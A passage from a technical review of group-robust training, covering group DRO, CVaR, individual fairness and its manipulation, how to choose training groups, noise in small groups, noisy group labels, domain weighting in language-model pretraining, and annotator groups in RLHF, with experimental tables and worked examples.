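| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with added contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

CVaR and chi-square DRO closed about half the gap between ERM and group DRO without using group labels in their training objectives. This shows that the equivalence with ERM need not hold for a limited model trained on a smooth loss. Still, both methods got fewer than a quarter of the examples in their worst group right. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation across runs, which had a standard deviation of more than five points.

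Zhai's experiments on the same dataset used BERT, a pretrained language model, and CVaR did no better than ERM. CVaR may have had more room to improve on ERM with the linear classifier, because ERM failed almost completely on one group there. Neither experiment is a good guide to large current models, but together they suggest that robust training without groups helps most when ordinary training fails almost completely on a group.

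The method in the last row combines the two approaches. It minimizes a weighted average of the worst group's loss and the highest loss within a "bulk" of typical comments, and it excludes comments outside the bulk from training. It beat group DRO on both measures, but filtering the data the same way without the extra term did not help. Protection against unnamed changes can therefore add to what the named groups provide, even if it is a poor replacement for them.

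### Comparing individuals

A different way to avoid groups is to compare people directly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012, partly because a model can satisfy rules about group averages while treating people within the groups unfairly. It requires that similar people get similar predictions:

$$D\big(M(p),M(q)\big)\le d(p,q),$$

where d measures how different persons p and q are and D measures how different the model M's predictions for them are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their predicted chances of success may differ by at most 0.1.

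Räz (2022) shows in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that this rule can be manipulated too. Suppose a fair scoring system accepts everyone with at least 60 points, and most people between 60 and 65 belong to one minority. Lowering every score by 6 points leaves the differences between people unchanged, so the rule still holds, but most of the newly rejected people belong to that minority.

A subtler manipulation folds the scale. Scores below 60 stay the same, scores from 60 to 70 are mirrored into the range from 60 down to 50, and scores above 70 fall by 20. Someone with 68 points gets 52, and someone with 62 gets 58. No two people end up further apart than before, so the new scores pass the test, even though weaker candidates between 60 and 70 rank above stronger ones. If most people in that range belong to one group, its best members lose their places, and the poor results of those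 chosen instead could later be used to excuse discrimination. Both manipulations also affect people outside the group, so they work best against one group when groups are unevenly distributed over the scores. Even with an equal mix, folding can suit someone who cares more about hurting one group than about sparing the other. Rules about group averages would catch some of these cases.

The choice of distance matters even more. If the features identify each person uniquely and the distance between any two people is 1, every model passes, provided that predictions can differ by at most 1. If everyone counts as identical, only a model that gives everyone the same prediction passes. These two extremes resemble the finest and coarsest partitions. Räz makes the connection exact for a version in which people count as identical when they have the same true chances of each outcome. The true chances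 then divide people into groups, and a model satisfies this version only if it gives everyone within a group the same prediction.

Dwork and colleagues regard the need to choose a distance as an advantage, because it makes a society's view of fairness explicit and open to debate. That is a reasonable defense, but the debate would raise much the same questions as one about groups. People disagree as much about whether two applicants with equal grades from very different schools are similar as about whether their schools should define a group. Individual fairness also doesn't require accuracy, since a model that rejects everyone satisfies it.

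### Where a minimum size is enough

Robust training without groups is most promising where labels are reliable, errors differ in size and the minimum group size has a practical meaning for the people involved. A company that wants to keep at least 95% of its users reasonably satisfied has a reason to choose α = 0.05, but a hospital that owes accurate diagnoses to a minority of 0.5% would need a smaller value. The loss must also reflect what users care about. In the autocomplete experiment, workers' comments suggested that they cared more about completing slang than common words, although the training loss did not distinguish between the two.

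A speech recognizer would make a good test. Researchers could measure the share of words it gets wrong for each speaker, have listeners correct the transcripts, and record each speaker's accent without using it in training or model selection. They would fix α in advance, then compare ERM, CVaR and group DRO on every accent with a share of at least α. To pass, CVaR would have to lower the error for the worst-served accents, since it could instead concentrate on speakers with poor microphones without helping those accents. Researchers could then gradually add wrong transcripts to find how much label noise CVaR can tolerate before ERM becomes the safer choice.

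## Which groups to train on and how fine to make them

Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic model to work as well for women as for men. On the social view, men and women are the natural groups to train on. On the causal view, sex may have nothing to do with the model's errors, so the hospital should train on groups defined by whatever causes them and use men and women only to check the result. The views also differ on how finely to divide the patients. A finer partition can separate out patients whom a broad category hides, such as the Brazilian patients whom a Boston hospital recorded as white, but it leaves fewer examples in each group.

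### A gap with a hidden cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* describes a chest X-ray model that diagnosed disease more accurately in one sex than in the other. Researchers rebalanced the data by sex and altered the parts of the images that differ between men and women, but the gap remained. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease, were more common in one sex's images than in the other's. When researchers balanced the test images for these devices, the model did equally well for both sexes.

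The paper recreates this situation in four datasets. Each has a label, a spurious attribute that usually matches the label in training, and a second attribute whose groups show a gap in accuracy.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Visible attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | background color | digit color | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex | 3,225 |
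| CelebA | blond hair | gender | smiling | 12,500 |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | mention of gender | mention of religion | 8,900 |

The visible attribute divides each dataset in half. The spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of the training examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the test data, it matches in 50% of the examples in each half, so it doesn't help predict the label. ERM learned to rely on the spurious attribute during training. On the chest X-rays, ERM's accuracy fell from 90% on validation images with the same bias as the training data to 66% on the test images.

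The researchers then tried group DRO, resampling (which draws equally from every group) and two methods that change the network itself. One gives each group its own output layer, and the other trains the network's internal features to look alike across groups. The researchers used 15 groupings for group DRO and resampling, and 12 for the other two methods. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

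Some groupings raised AUC by more than 0.10 over ERM, while others lowered it by up to 0.04. The methods that change the network could lower it further. On MNIST, making the features alike across digit colors lowered AUC by 0.14. The next table shows accuracy on the worse-served half of the test data and the gap between the halves, averaged over group DRO, resampling and the four datasets.

| Training groups | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap |
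|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Visible attribute | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Visible attribute × label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Spurious attribute | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Spurious attribute matches the label or not | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| Spurious attribute × label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| All three | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Training on the groups that showed the gap did not help them and worked about as well as training on random groups. Training on groups formed by combining the spurious attribute with the label helped a great deal, even though those groups are defined without the visible attribute. The researchers conclude that an observed gap between groups is not a sufficient reason to train on them, but they still recommend measuring fairness on the groups that people care about.

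The evidence for a benefit is stronger than the evidence for harm. The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is less than half a standard deviation. Random groups did equally badly, so the loss probably comes from using group DRO or resampling at all, not from choosing sex or smiling as the attribute. The researchers also tuned their settings for ERM and used them for every other method, which may have hurt group DRO because it often needs stronger regularization.

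The averages also combine datasets with different gaps between the halves. On the test data, ERM's gap was 19 percentage points on MNIST's colored digits and 5 on the chest X-rays, but less than 1 on CelebA and Civil Comments. The rise from 0.705 to 0.779 therefore mostly reflects better accuracy on both halves, and most of the evidence about closing a gap comes from MNIST.

### How close reweighting can get to unbiased data

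The researchers explain these results by asking how closely each partition can approach the unbiased test distribution. The label and the two attributes divide the data into eight cells, each with a 1/8 share of the test data. If cell j has a share $w_j$ after reweighting, the distance is

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac18\,\ln\frac{1/8}{w_j}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every cell has its test share. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but this order reproduces its figures.) Zhou and colleagues' test for partitions checks only whether reweighting can reach an ideal distribution, whereas D also measures how far short reweighting falls.

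The eight cells have training shares of 23.75%, 1.25%, 20% and 5%, with two cells at each share, which gives D = 0.527. Reweighting men and women cannot reduce D, because the pacemaker still matches the disease in 95% of one sex's images and 80% of the other's, whatever weight each sex gets. Grouping by both pacemaker and disease lets training reduce D to 0.113, and using all eight cells as groups reduces it to zero.

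The 0.113 remains because the rare combinations of pacemaker and disease come mostly from one sex. With equal weight on the four combinations, the pacemaker matches the disease in half of all images, but by the published proportions it still matches in 73% of one sex's images and 36% of the other's. The paper describes this as a new correlation between the visible attribute and the label. More exactly, the pacemaker predicts the disease once a model also takes sex into account, though sex alone still does not predict it.

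Groupings with a smaller D gave a higher AUC on the test data, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. This relationship is less precise than it looks because the 15 groupings have almost no intermediate values of D. For group DRO, D is 0.527 for six groupings, between 0.113 and 0.118 for eight, and zero for one. The correlations therefore mainly confirm that groups work when they separate the examples in which the spurious attribute is misleading.

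The theoretical link between D and accuracy is also loose. The researchers cite a bound in which test error can exceed training error by up to √(D/2), which is 51 percentage points at D = 0.527 and 24 points at D = 0.113. Developers can calculate D only if they know the cause of the bias and the distribution of the future data, and the researchers acknowledge that both are rarely available outside experiments like theirs.

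### When the protected group matters in itself

In all four datasets, the researchers made sure that the visible attribute was not itself a source of bias. Men and women differed only in how often the presence of a pacemaker matched the presence of disease. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out other kinds of bias, such as having too little data on one group or a disease that looks different in different groups. In those cases, the protected attribute may also be the right one for defining the training groups.

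Follow-up research suggests that this varies from group to group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On one set of chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On photographs of skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Across the real datasets, the estimated gain from raising a group's share from 0% to 100% ranged from zero to about 14 percentage points.

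The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal features predicted this gain better than a group's scarcity in the original data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was a reliable predictor. Alloula and colleagues partly explained this with a proof for models in which only the last layer is retrained. They showed that if two groups have nearly the same features among examples with the same label, changing their shares of the training data cannot change the accuracy for either group by much. The evidence that separated groups do benefit is mostly correlational.

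Developers could use this check before adding an attribute to the partition, since it takes far less compute than training many models. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because the experiments varied each group's share as a whole, and breaking a spurious correlation requires changing the share of particular combinations of attribute and label.

The evidence shows that the best training groups sometimes differ from the protected groups, but not how often. To find out, researchers could take several datasets with a gap between men and women and give the gap a different cause in each: a spurious attribute, too few women, a disease with different signs in women, or wrong diagnoses in women's records. For each cause, they would compare training groups defined by sex and the label, by the suspected cause and the label, and by all three. They would tune each method separately and score each one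 on men and women. If grouping by sex and the label worked best when data were scarce or symptoms differed, developers would need to identify the cause of the gap before choosing groups. If grouping by all three did nearly as well as the best option for every cause, developers could use it by default wherever they had enough data.

### Finer groups in experiments

Adding attributes to the partition makes the groups smaller. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that more granular groups had no significant effect, and suggests that dividing groups further is unlikely to hurt. Much of the evidence comes from randomly splitting each group in half. When groups were based on the spurious attribute and the label, accuracy on the worse half of the test data was 0.779 before the split and 0.778 after.

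Splitting groups at random doesn't change which populations can be formed by mixing them, as the geometry of mixtures showed, so this experiment could not show a benefit from finer groups. It could show harm from smaller samples, but the samples were not very small. Even in the chest X-rays, the smallest dataset, the rarest combination of pacemaker and disease made up 6.25% of the images, or about 200 images before the split and 100 per group after it.

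In one experiment with real categories, on Civil Comments, researchers split comments that mention gender into those about men and those about other genders, and separated mentions of Christianity from mentions of other religions. This finer partition hardly changed AUC with either group DRO or resampling. *STaR-DRO* also reports similar results whether text annotations are grouped by code or by the finer sub-code. Neither experiment used groups nearly as small as a few dozen examples.

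In a more relevant experiment, described in an appendix to the paper, the researchers ran Just Train Twice, which trains without group labels, and used different validation groups to choose its settings. On the chest X-rays, choosing by the four combinations of pacemaker and disease gave an AUC of 0.791. Choosing by all eight cells gave 0.682, which was worse than ERM's 0.740. The rarest cell makes up 1.25% of this dataset, or about 40 images, so the chosen settings may have looked best by chance. But small cells can't be the whole explanation, because choosing by pacemaker alone, which makes larger groups, gave only 0.695.

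### Noise in small groups

Groups shrink quickly as developers add attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label make 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups. A dataset of 100,000 people would average about 49 per group, but people are never spread evenly. If each attribute applied to 20% of people independently, the expected number of people with all ten would be about 0.01.

Taking the maximum measured error rate over many small groups overstates the worst group's true error rate. Suppose a model's true error rate is 0.20 in each of 100 groups, and each group has 25 test examples. The measured error rate of a single group then has a standard deviation of 0.08. The worst of the 100 will usually show 10 or 11 errors, a measured error rate of 0.40 or 0.44. With 1,000 examples per group, the worst measured rate would be about 0.23.

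Someone who took the 0.40 as that cell's true error rate would look for a cause that does not exist, and in a new sample a different cell would probably be the worst. The same noise affects the choice between models. A second model with a true error rate of 0.25 in every cell would average a worst-cell error of about 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the first. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the second would tie or beat the first about a fifth of the time.

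Training has a similar problem, because group DRO puts weight on whichever cells have the highest losses in the sample. A flexible model can then lower its loss on the training examples in those cells without improving on other members of the same groups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proves that fairness on very small groups in the training data does not guarantee fairness for them on test data, and it finds the same in experiments.

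### How much data many groups require

In theory, the best methods for training on k groups need about (d + k)/ε² examples in total, where ε is the precision and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. Each new group therefore adds to the requirement without multiplying it. But according to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025), this rate relies on adaptive sampling, in which the learner decides during training which groups to draw more examples from. The best known methods that fix the sample in advance need about dk/ε².

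The next table compares the two for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Sampling | 16 groups | 2,048 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Fixed in advance | 6.4 million | 819 million |

The absolute numbers are not practical estimates, but the comparison shows how much it matters whether data can be collected on request. A company that pays people to record speech can ask for more speakers with a particular accent, while a hospital with a fixed archive can't obtain more past patients with a rare combination of traits. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the company wouldn't need to adjust its sampling constantly, because the number of sampling rounds can grow roughly with the square root of the number of groups, which gives about 45 rounds for 2,048 groups.

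An algorithm in Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, shows where the savings come from. It trains one model on an equal mixture of all the groups. If the model's average excess loss is at most ε, no more than half the groups can have an excess loss of 2ε or more. The algorithm tests every group, sets aside those on which the model already does well, and trains a new model on the rest. If each round halves the number of groups left, 2,048 groups take about 11 rounds. Each group keeps the model that worked for it, so the result may be several models, and choosing among them requires knowing a person's group at prediction time.

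The tests can require more examples than the training. If labels contain random errors, the algorithm may have to distinguish a group with an unavoidable error rate of 25% from one with 26%. That takes on the order of 1/ε² examples per group, where ε is the difference between the two rates. For ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 examples per group, or about 20 million for 2,048 groups. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that every method needs this many examples unless it learns each group separately, even when a single classifier is the best possible one for every group.

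Training on many groups takes less data in two cases. Nguyen and colleagues save data when only a few groups have clearly high losses, although their method must first sample every group to find them. Okoroafor shows that when each group has some model that makes no mistakes on it, and the groups can be listed, the data needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², a hundredfold difference at ε = 0.01. Even then, small groups get weak guarantees, because the bound in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) also loosens as a group's share of the population shrinks.

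### Ways to stabilize small groups

Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group of $n_g$ examples. This gives small groups more weight in training but doesn't make their losses less noisy. In the example with 25 people in every cell, it would add the same amount to the loss of all 100 cells and leave the misleading ranking unchanged. The group DRO experiments in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* used the adjustment with C = 1, so their results on finer groups may not apply to group DRO without it.

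Pooling addresses the noise more directly. Developers can merge small groups before training, as Koh and colleagues did when they combined several religions in *WILDS*, but this hides any differences between the merged groups. The cap that Soma and colleagues describe keeps the groups separate and limits the weight each one can get. With 100 groups and a cap of 10%, the objective is the average loss of the worst ten. In the example where every cell has a true error rate of 0.20, this lowers the apparent worst result from about 0.42 to 0.35. But a group with a truly high loss can never get more than a tenth of the weight.

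Developers can also keep broad groups in the training objective alongside the narrow ones. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* found that leaving out groups defined by a single attribute could make results less fair for those groups, even when the model was fair to the intersectional groups. Including the single-attribute groups did not make results less fair for the intersectional ones. Broad groups have more data, so the model can meet the requirements set for them more reliably on new people.

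Soft membership deals with examples that do not clearly belong to one group. In Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, each example has a probability $q_{ig}$ of belonging to group g, and training minimizes

$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i. A photograph of a landbird on a marsh might count as 0.7 of an example for landbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. A separate classifier, trained on a small set with group labels, estimates the probabilities.

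This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% on CelebA and 91.0% on Waterbirds with group labels for the validation data only. Group DRO, which also used group labels for all the training data, reached 88.7% and 90.7%. These differences are within about one standard deviation, so the method's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer labels. Ghosal and Li still reached 89.4% on CelebA with only 988 labeled images. Soft membership doesn't add examples of a rare group. If 56 waterbirds on land are replaced by partial memberships that are spread over more photographs but still add up to 56, the group contains about the same amount of information.

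A good experiment on fineness would separate the benefit of meaningful divisions from the harm of small groups. Researchers could take a large dataset with real nested categories, such as broad ethnic groups and the nationalities within them, and train on the broad groups, on the nationalities, and on random groups of the same sizes as the nationalities. The difference in results between the broad and random groups would measure the harm from small samples, and the difference between the random groups and the nationalities would measure the benefit of the finer information. Researchers could repeat this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples in the smallest group, with and without pooling, to find the size at which splitting starts to help. The test set would need thousands of people of every nationality to keep the scores from being too noisy.

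### Wrong group labels

A finer partition also requires more detailed records, which give more opportunities for mistakes. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey, census data go out of date, and developers sometimes guess group membership from a postal code or a photograph.

Labeling mistakes in a large group can fill a small group with examples that don't belong there. CelebA's training images include 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women. If someone reversed 10% of the gender labels at random, 2,288 women would join the 1,248 correctly labeled men in the "blond men" group. Only 35% of that group would be men, so giving it more weight would mostly give more weight to women.

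In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of error in methods that retrain only a network's last layer. They proved that, in an idealized model with two equally common classes, the benefit of reweighting shrinks steadily as the share of reversed labels rises. At 50%, the labels carry no information and reweighting gives the same result as ERM.

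They then compared these methods with one that uses no group labels in training. It fits a deliberately simple model, treats the examples that this model gets wrong as the minority, and gives them extra weight. On CelebA, this method did better than the methods with group labels once 10% of those labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, it matched them at 5% and did better at 10%. At 10%, retraining without any reweighting was also competitive. Label errors made little difference on Waterbirds, where the researchers retrained on data with balanced backgrounds. When two groups are the same size, equal error rates move as many examples in one direction as in the other, so neither group ends up dominated by examples from the other.

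Stromberg and colleagues recommend ignoring group labels in training if there is reason to doubt them. But they tuned every method on a separate set with correct group labels, which a developer with unreliable records may not have.

The results on label errors in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* seem more encouraging. Group DRO and resampling got worse when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy on the worse half of the test data was still 0.741 at the highest error rate of 50%, compared with 0.705 for ERM. The results are probably better because the researchers assigned wrong labels in proportion to the original group sizes, so a small group received few examples from other groups. Even at the 50% setting, more than half of the examples labeled as a rare combination still belonged to it. People's mistakes may follow either pattern, and the overall error rate doesn't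 show which.

The same distinction matters for theoretical guarantees. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove that if a model satisfies a fairness rule for the recorded groups, its violation for a true group is at most the distance between the distributions of the true and the recorded group. If the recorded group has the correct size, that distance is at most the share of true members with a wrong label. For example, if 10% of such a group's members are mislabeled, a gap in acceptance rates that is zero for the recorded group can be at most 10 percentage points for the true group.

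The condition about size fails in the CelebA example because the recorded group of blond men is two and a half times as large as the true one. Only 10% of the blond men are mislabeled, but 65% of the recorded group are women, so the distance could be as high as 0.65. Developers can therefore badly underestimate the problem if they know how often members of a small group are mislabeled but not how often outsiders are recorded as members.

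Wang and colleagues offer two remedies. One trains the model to be fair for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded group's distribution, which can be overly cautious. The other uses a small dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate the probability that each person belongs to each true group. The recorded category can be of a different kind from the true one, such as country of residence used as a guide to the language a person speaks at home.

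Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the first remedy to AUC in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*. They reversed up to half of the group labels in income records and in a dataset of real and fake faces. As the share of wrong labels rose, two existing fairness methods left larger differences between the groups' AUC and the overall AUC. No one can check the recorded demographics of AI-generated faces, because there is no real person to ask.

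To decide when developers should ignore unreliable group labels, researchers would need to apply both patterns of error to the same datasets and vary the size of the smallest group. They would also need to put the same errors into the validation data and measure how much adding a small sample of verified labels helps. These experiments could show the error rate at which training without group labels becomes the better choice for a given group size and pattern of error. A hospital could then check a few hundred records to see whether its own error rate was above that threshold.

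## Groups in the training of language models

Most of the experiments so far trained classifiers on data with a short list of possible groups. Language models are trained in several stages, each with a different kind of group. The groups consist of documents in pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, of people when the model learns from human preferences, and of problems when it is trained to reason.

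### Domains of text in pretraining

Developers assemble pretraining text from many sources and usually treat each source as a group, called a domain. In SlimPajama-6B, a small public collection, 54.1% of the text comes from a web crawl, 3.7% from books and 3.1% from Wikipedia. Each domain has a weight, the share of the training text that developers draw from it.

DoReMi, a method from 2023, chose these weights with group DRO. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey, describe how it works. Developers first train a small reference model. They then train a second small model, the proxy, on the objective

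$$\min_\theta\ \max_w\ \sum_k w_k\big[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of domain k and the weights sum to one. The bracket is the excess loss over the reference model, so a domain doesn't gain weight merely because its text is hard to predict. The algorithm updates the weights and the proxy in turn and averages the weights over the whole run. The full-size model then trains on that fixed mixture in the ordinary way.

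The final model therefore never trains on the worst-group objective, which only selects its data. The purpose also differs, because developers have no obligation to achieve low loss on a particular domain such as Wikipedia. They use the worst domain to find, with little compute, a data mixture that makes the model better overall.

*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares DoReMi with training that counts every example equally. On a model with 300 million parameters, DoReMi lowered validation perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, from 4.13 to 3.30 and raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 35.4% to 36.5%. On a model with 3 billion parameters and a different text collection, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. By the survey's estimate, DoReMi would add about 19% to the computation needed to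 train a model with a billion parameters.

All the documents in a domain share one weight, so reweighting cannot increase the share of medical pages from the web crawl without also increasing the share of celebrity gossip.

### Redrawing the domains

In 2025, Wettig and colleagues proposed organizing web pages by topic and format instead of source. *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Wettig and colleagues' finding that science pages helped most with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while pages about the home helped with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A partition by source cannot separate science pages from pages about the home.

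Yang and colleagues tested the same weighting methods on two partitions. They took three models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on a different collection of web text, and continued training them on mathematics, mixing in some of the original text to keep the models from losing their earlier abilities. One partition had two domains, general text and mathematics. The other used a classifier to split each of these into 26 topics, for 52 domains in all.

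One of the weighting methods, RegMix, trains many tiny models on different mixtures and uses their results to predict the best mixture. The researchers' method, the agent, is a small network that adjusts the mixture during training. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks, eight general and four mathematical.

| Original text | RegMix, 2 domains | RegMix, 52 domains | Agent, 2 domains | Agent, 52 domains |
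|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 44.01 | 44.67 | 47.03 | 46.84 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 43.83 | 43.78 | 45.48 | 45.55 |
| Nemotron-CC | 44.13 | 44.86 | 45.80 | 45.90 |

Changing only the partition moved the score by less than one point. Switching from RegMix to the agent on the same partition raised it by one to three points. The agent gained almost nothing from the finer domains, although it was trained on them.

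With RegMix, the finer partition raised the general score and lowered the mathematics score for all three models, a change that the averages don't show. For the DCLM model, the general score rose from 51.4 to 53.2, while the mathematics score fell from 29.3 to 27.6. A developer who cared mainly about mathematics would prefer the coarser partition.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) found larger effects with a method called R&B ("Regroup and Balance"). The regrouping step converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters similar examples. The balancing step favors clusters whose gradients, the changes they would make to the model, also reduce the loss on other clusters. The researchers applied five weighting rules to both the original categories and the new clusters. The table gives the average loss on evaluation data for two collections of instructions,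 where lower is better.

| Weighting rule | Natural Instructions, original | Natural Instructions, regrouped | Dolly, original | Dolly, regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per group | 2.591 | 2.454 | 2.788 | 2.761 |
| Balance | 2.520 | 2.381 | 2.783 | 2.765 |
| DGA | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.787 | 2.761 |
| Aioli | 2.622 | 2.488 | 2.779 | 2.760 |
| Skill-It | 2.632 | 2.812 | 2.786 | 2.778 |

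On Natural Instructions, regrouping alone lowered the loss by 0.137 and balancing alone lowered it by 0.071. Together they lowered it by 0.210, almost exactly the sum of the two reductions. On Dolly, regrouping accounted for the whole gain, and balancing the new clusters made the loss slightly worse. But under Skill-It, regrouping raised the loss sharply. On a collection of reasoning examples, regrouping lowered the loss from 0.7517 to 0.7449, and balancing added nothing.

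Even the top row does not completely isolate the effect of the partition, because when groups get equal shares of the training, changing the groups also changes the weights of the examples. Suppose one task makes up 1% of the data. As one of 38 groups, it gets 2.6% of the training. If a clustering method instead merges it into one of 30 clusters, and that cluster holds 10% of the data, the task's share falls to about 0.33%. Some of the benefit of redrawing the groups may therefore come from the new weights and not from a more meaningful division.

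Ge and colleagues also tried many numbers of clusters and found that the best number varied widely between datasets, so regrouping required tuning that the original categories didn't. For these two collections, they trained language models with only 125 million parameters and measured average loss, which doesn't show whether regrouping helped the worst-served domain.

Xu, Sun and colleagues redraw the domains throughout training as the model changes. Their method, DoGraph, computes the gradient of each example, clusters examples whose gradients point in similar directions, and assigns a weight to each cluster. Early in training, the gradients of books, web pages and encyclopedia articles formed separate clusters. Later they overlapped, which suggests that the source of a text mattered less and less to what the model learned from it.

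DoGraph reached a perplexity of 3.09, compared with 3.30 for DoReMi, but it changed both the partition and the weighting rule. The researchers also tried other weighting rules on DoGraph's gradient clusters. The rule closest to group DRO, which favors clusters with the largest gradients, reached 3.31, no better than DoReMi with the old domains. This suggests that much of DoGraph's advantage comes from its weighting rule, although the comparison is rough because the two methods differ in other ways. A method that weights individual examples by their loss, without any domains, reached 3.10.

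There is no sign that these ways of drawing domains produce the same groups. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* sorted 115,839 documents by source, by meaning and by gradient. Clusters based on meaning matched the sources better than clusters based on gradients did, and the two sets of clusters matched each other least. The survey concludes that no definition of a domain is known to be generally best. Random groups of the same sizes as the clusters would again be a useful control.

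### Annotators as groups

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With a single reward model, people who supply few of the comparisons have little influence on it.

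MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, trains a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group u of annotators. It then looks for the policy π, meaning the model's rule for choosing answers, that does best for the least satisfied group:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and the last term penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states that developers can supply each annotator's group or use a clustering algorithm that comes with the method. Clustering avoids asking annotators demographic questions, but the resulting groups may not be ones that people would recognize.

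Group robust preference optimization, also from 2024, requires a group label. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model, and minimizes the largest average loss of any group. The policy also receives the label, so it can answer each group differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that, as with group DRO, a group whose loss is below the maximum may still be far from its own best result.

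### Small minorities

Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the least satisfied group is also small. The method trains that group's reward model only on the group's own comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from a minority, its reward model has only 100 training examples. Training the language model then raises the minority's predicted reward, which may not match what the minority wants.

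Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's comparisons and fits only the importance of each feature separately for each group. They tested both methods with simulated annotators. In a task based on film reviews, the majority preferred short answers and the minority preferred answers that were positive and fairly short. In a mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

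| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, considerably higher than either method. Sharing features helped at every minority size on the reviews, but only up to a 10% minority on mathematics, possibly because the two groups wanted nearly opposite styles and a larger minority had enough data of its own. Pooling small groups in a classifier involves the same compromise. The simulated preferences follow fixed formulas, so the share at which pooling stops helping could be quite different for real people.

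### Grouping by country or by age

Suppose a user asks how to tell a manager about a mistake, and a model can give an informal or a formal answer. Equal numbers of annotators come from two countries, and half of those in each country are younger. The table shows their average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Country X, younger | Country X, older | Country Y, younger | Country Y, older |
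|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer groups annotators by country, MaxMin training selects the informal answer, which scores 0.7 in both countries, because the formal one scores 0.8 in X but only 0.5 in Y. If the developer groups them by age, training selects the formal answer, which scores 0.65 in both age groups, because the informal one scores only 0.5 among older people. Alternating between the answers at random does not improve the worst group's score under either partition.

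With all four combinations as groups, the two answers tie under the objective, because both score 0.5 among older people in country Y. Neither of the coarser partitions would have revealed that this group needs a third answer.

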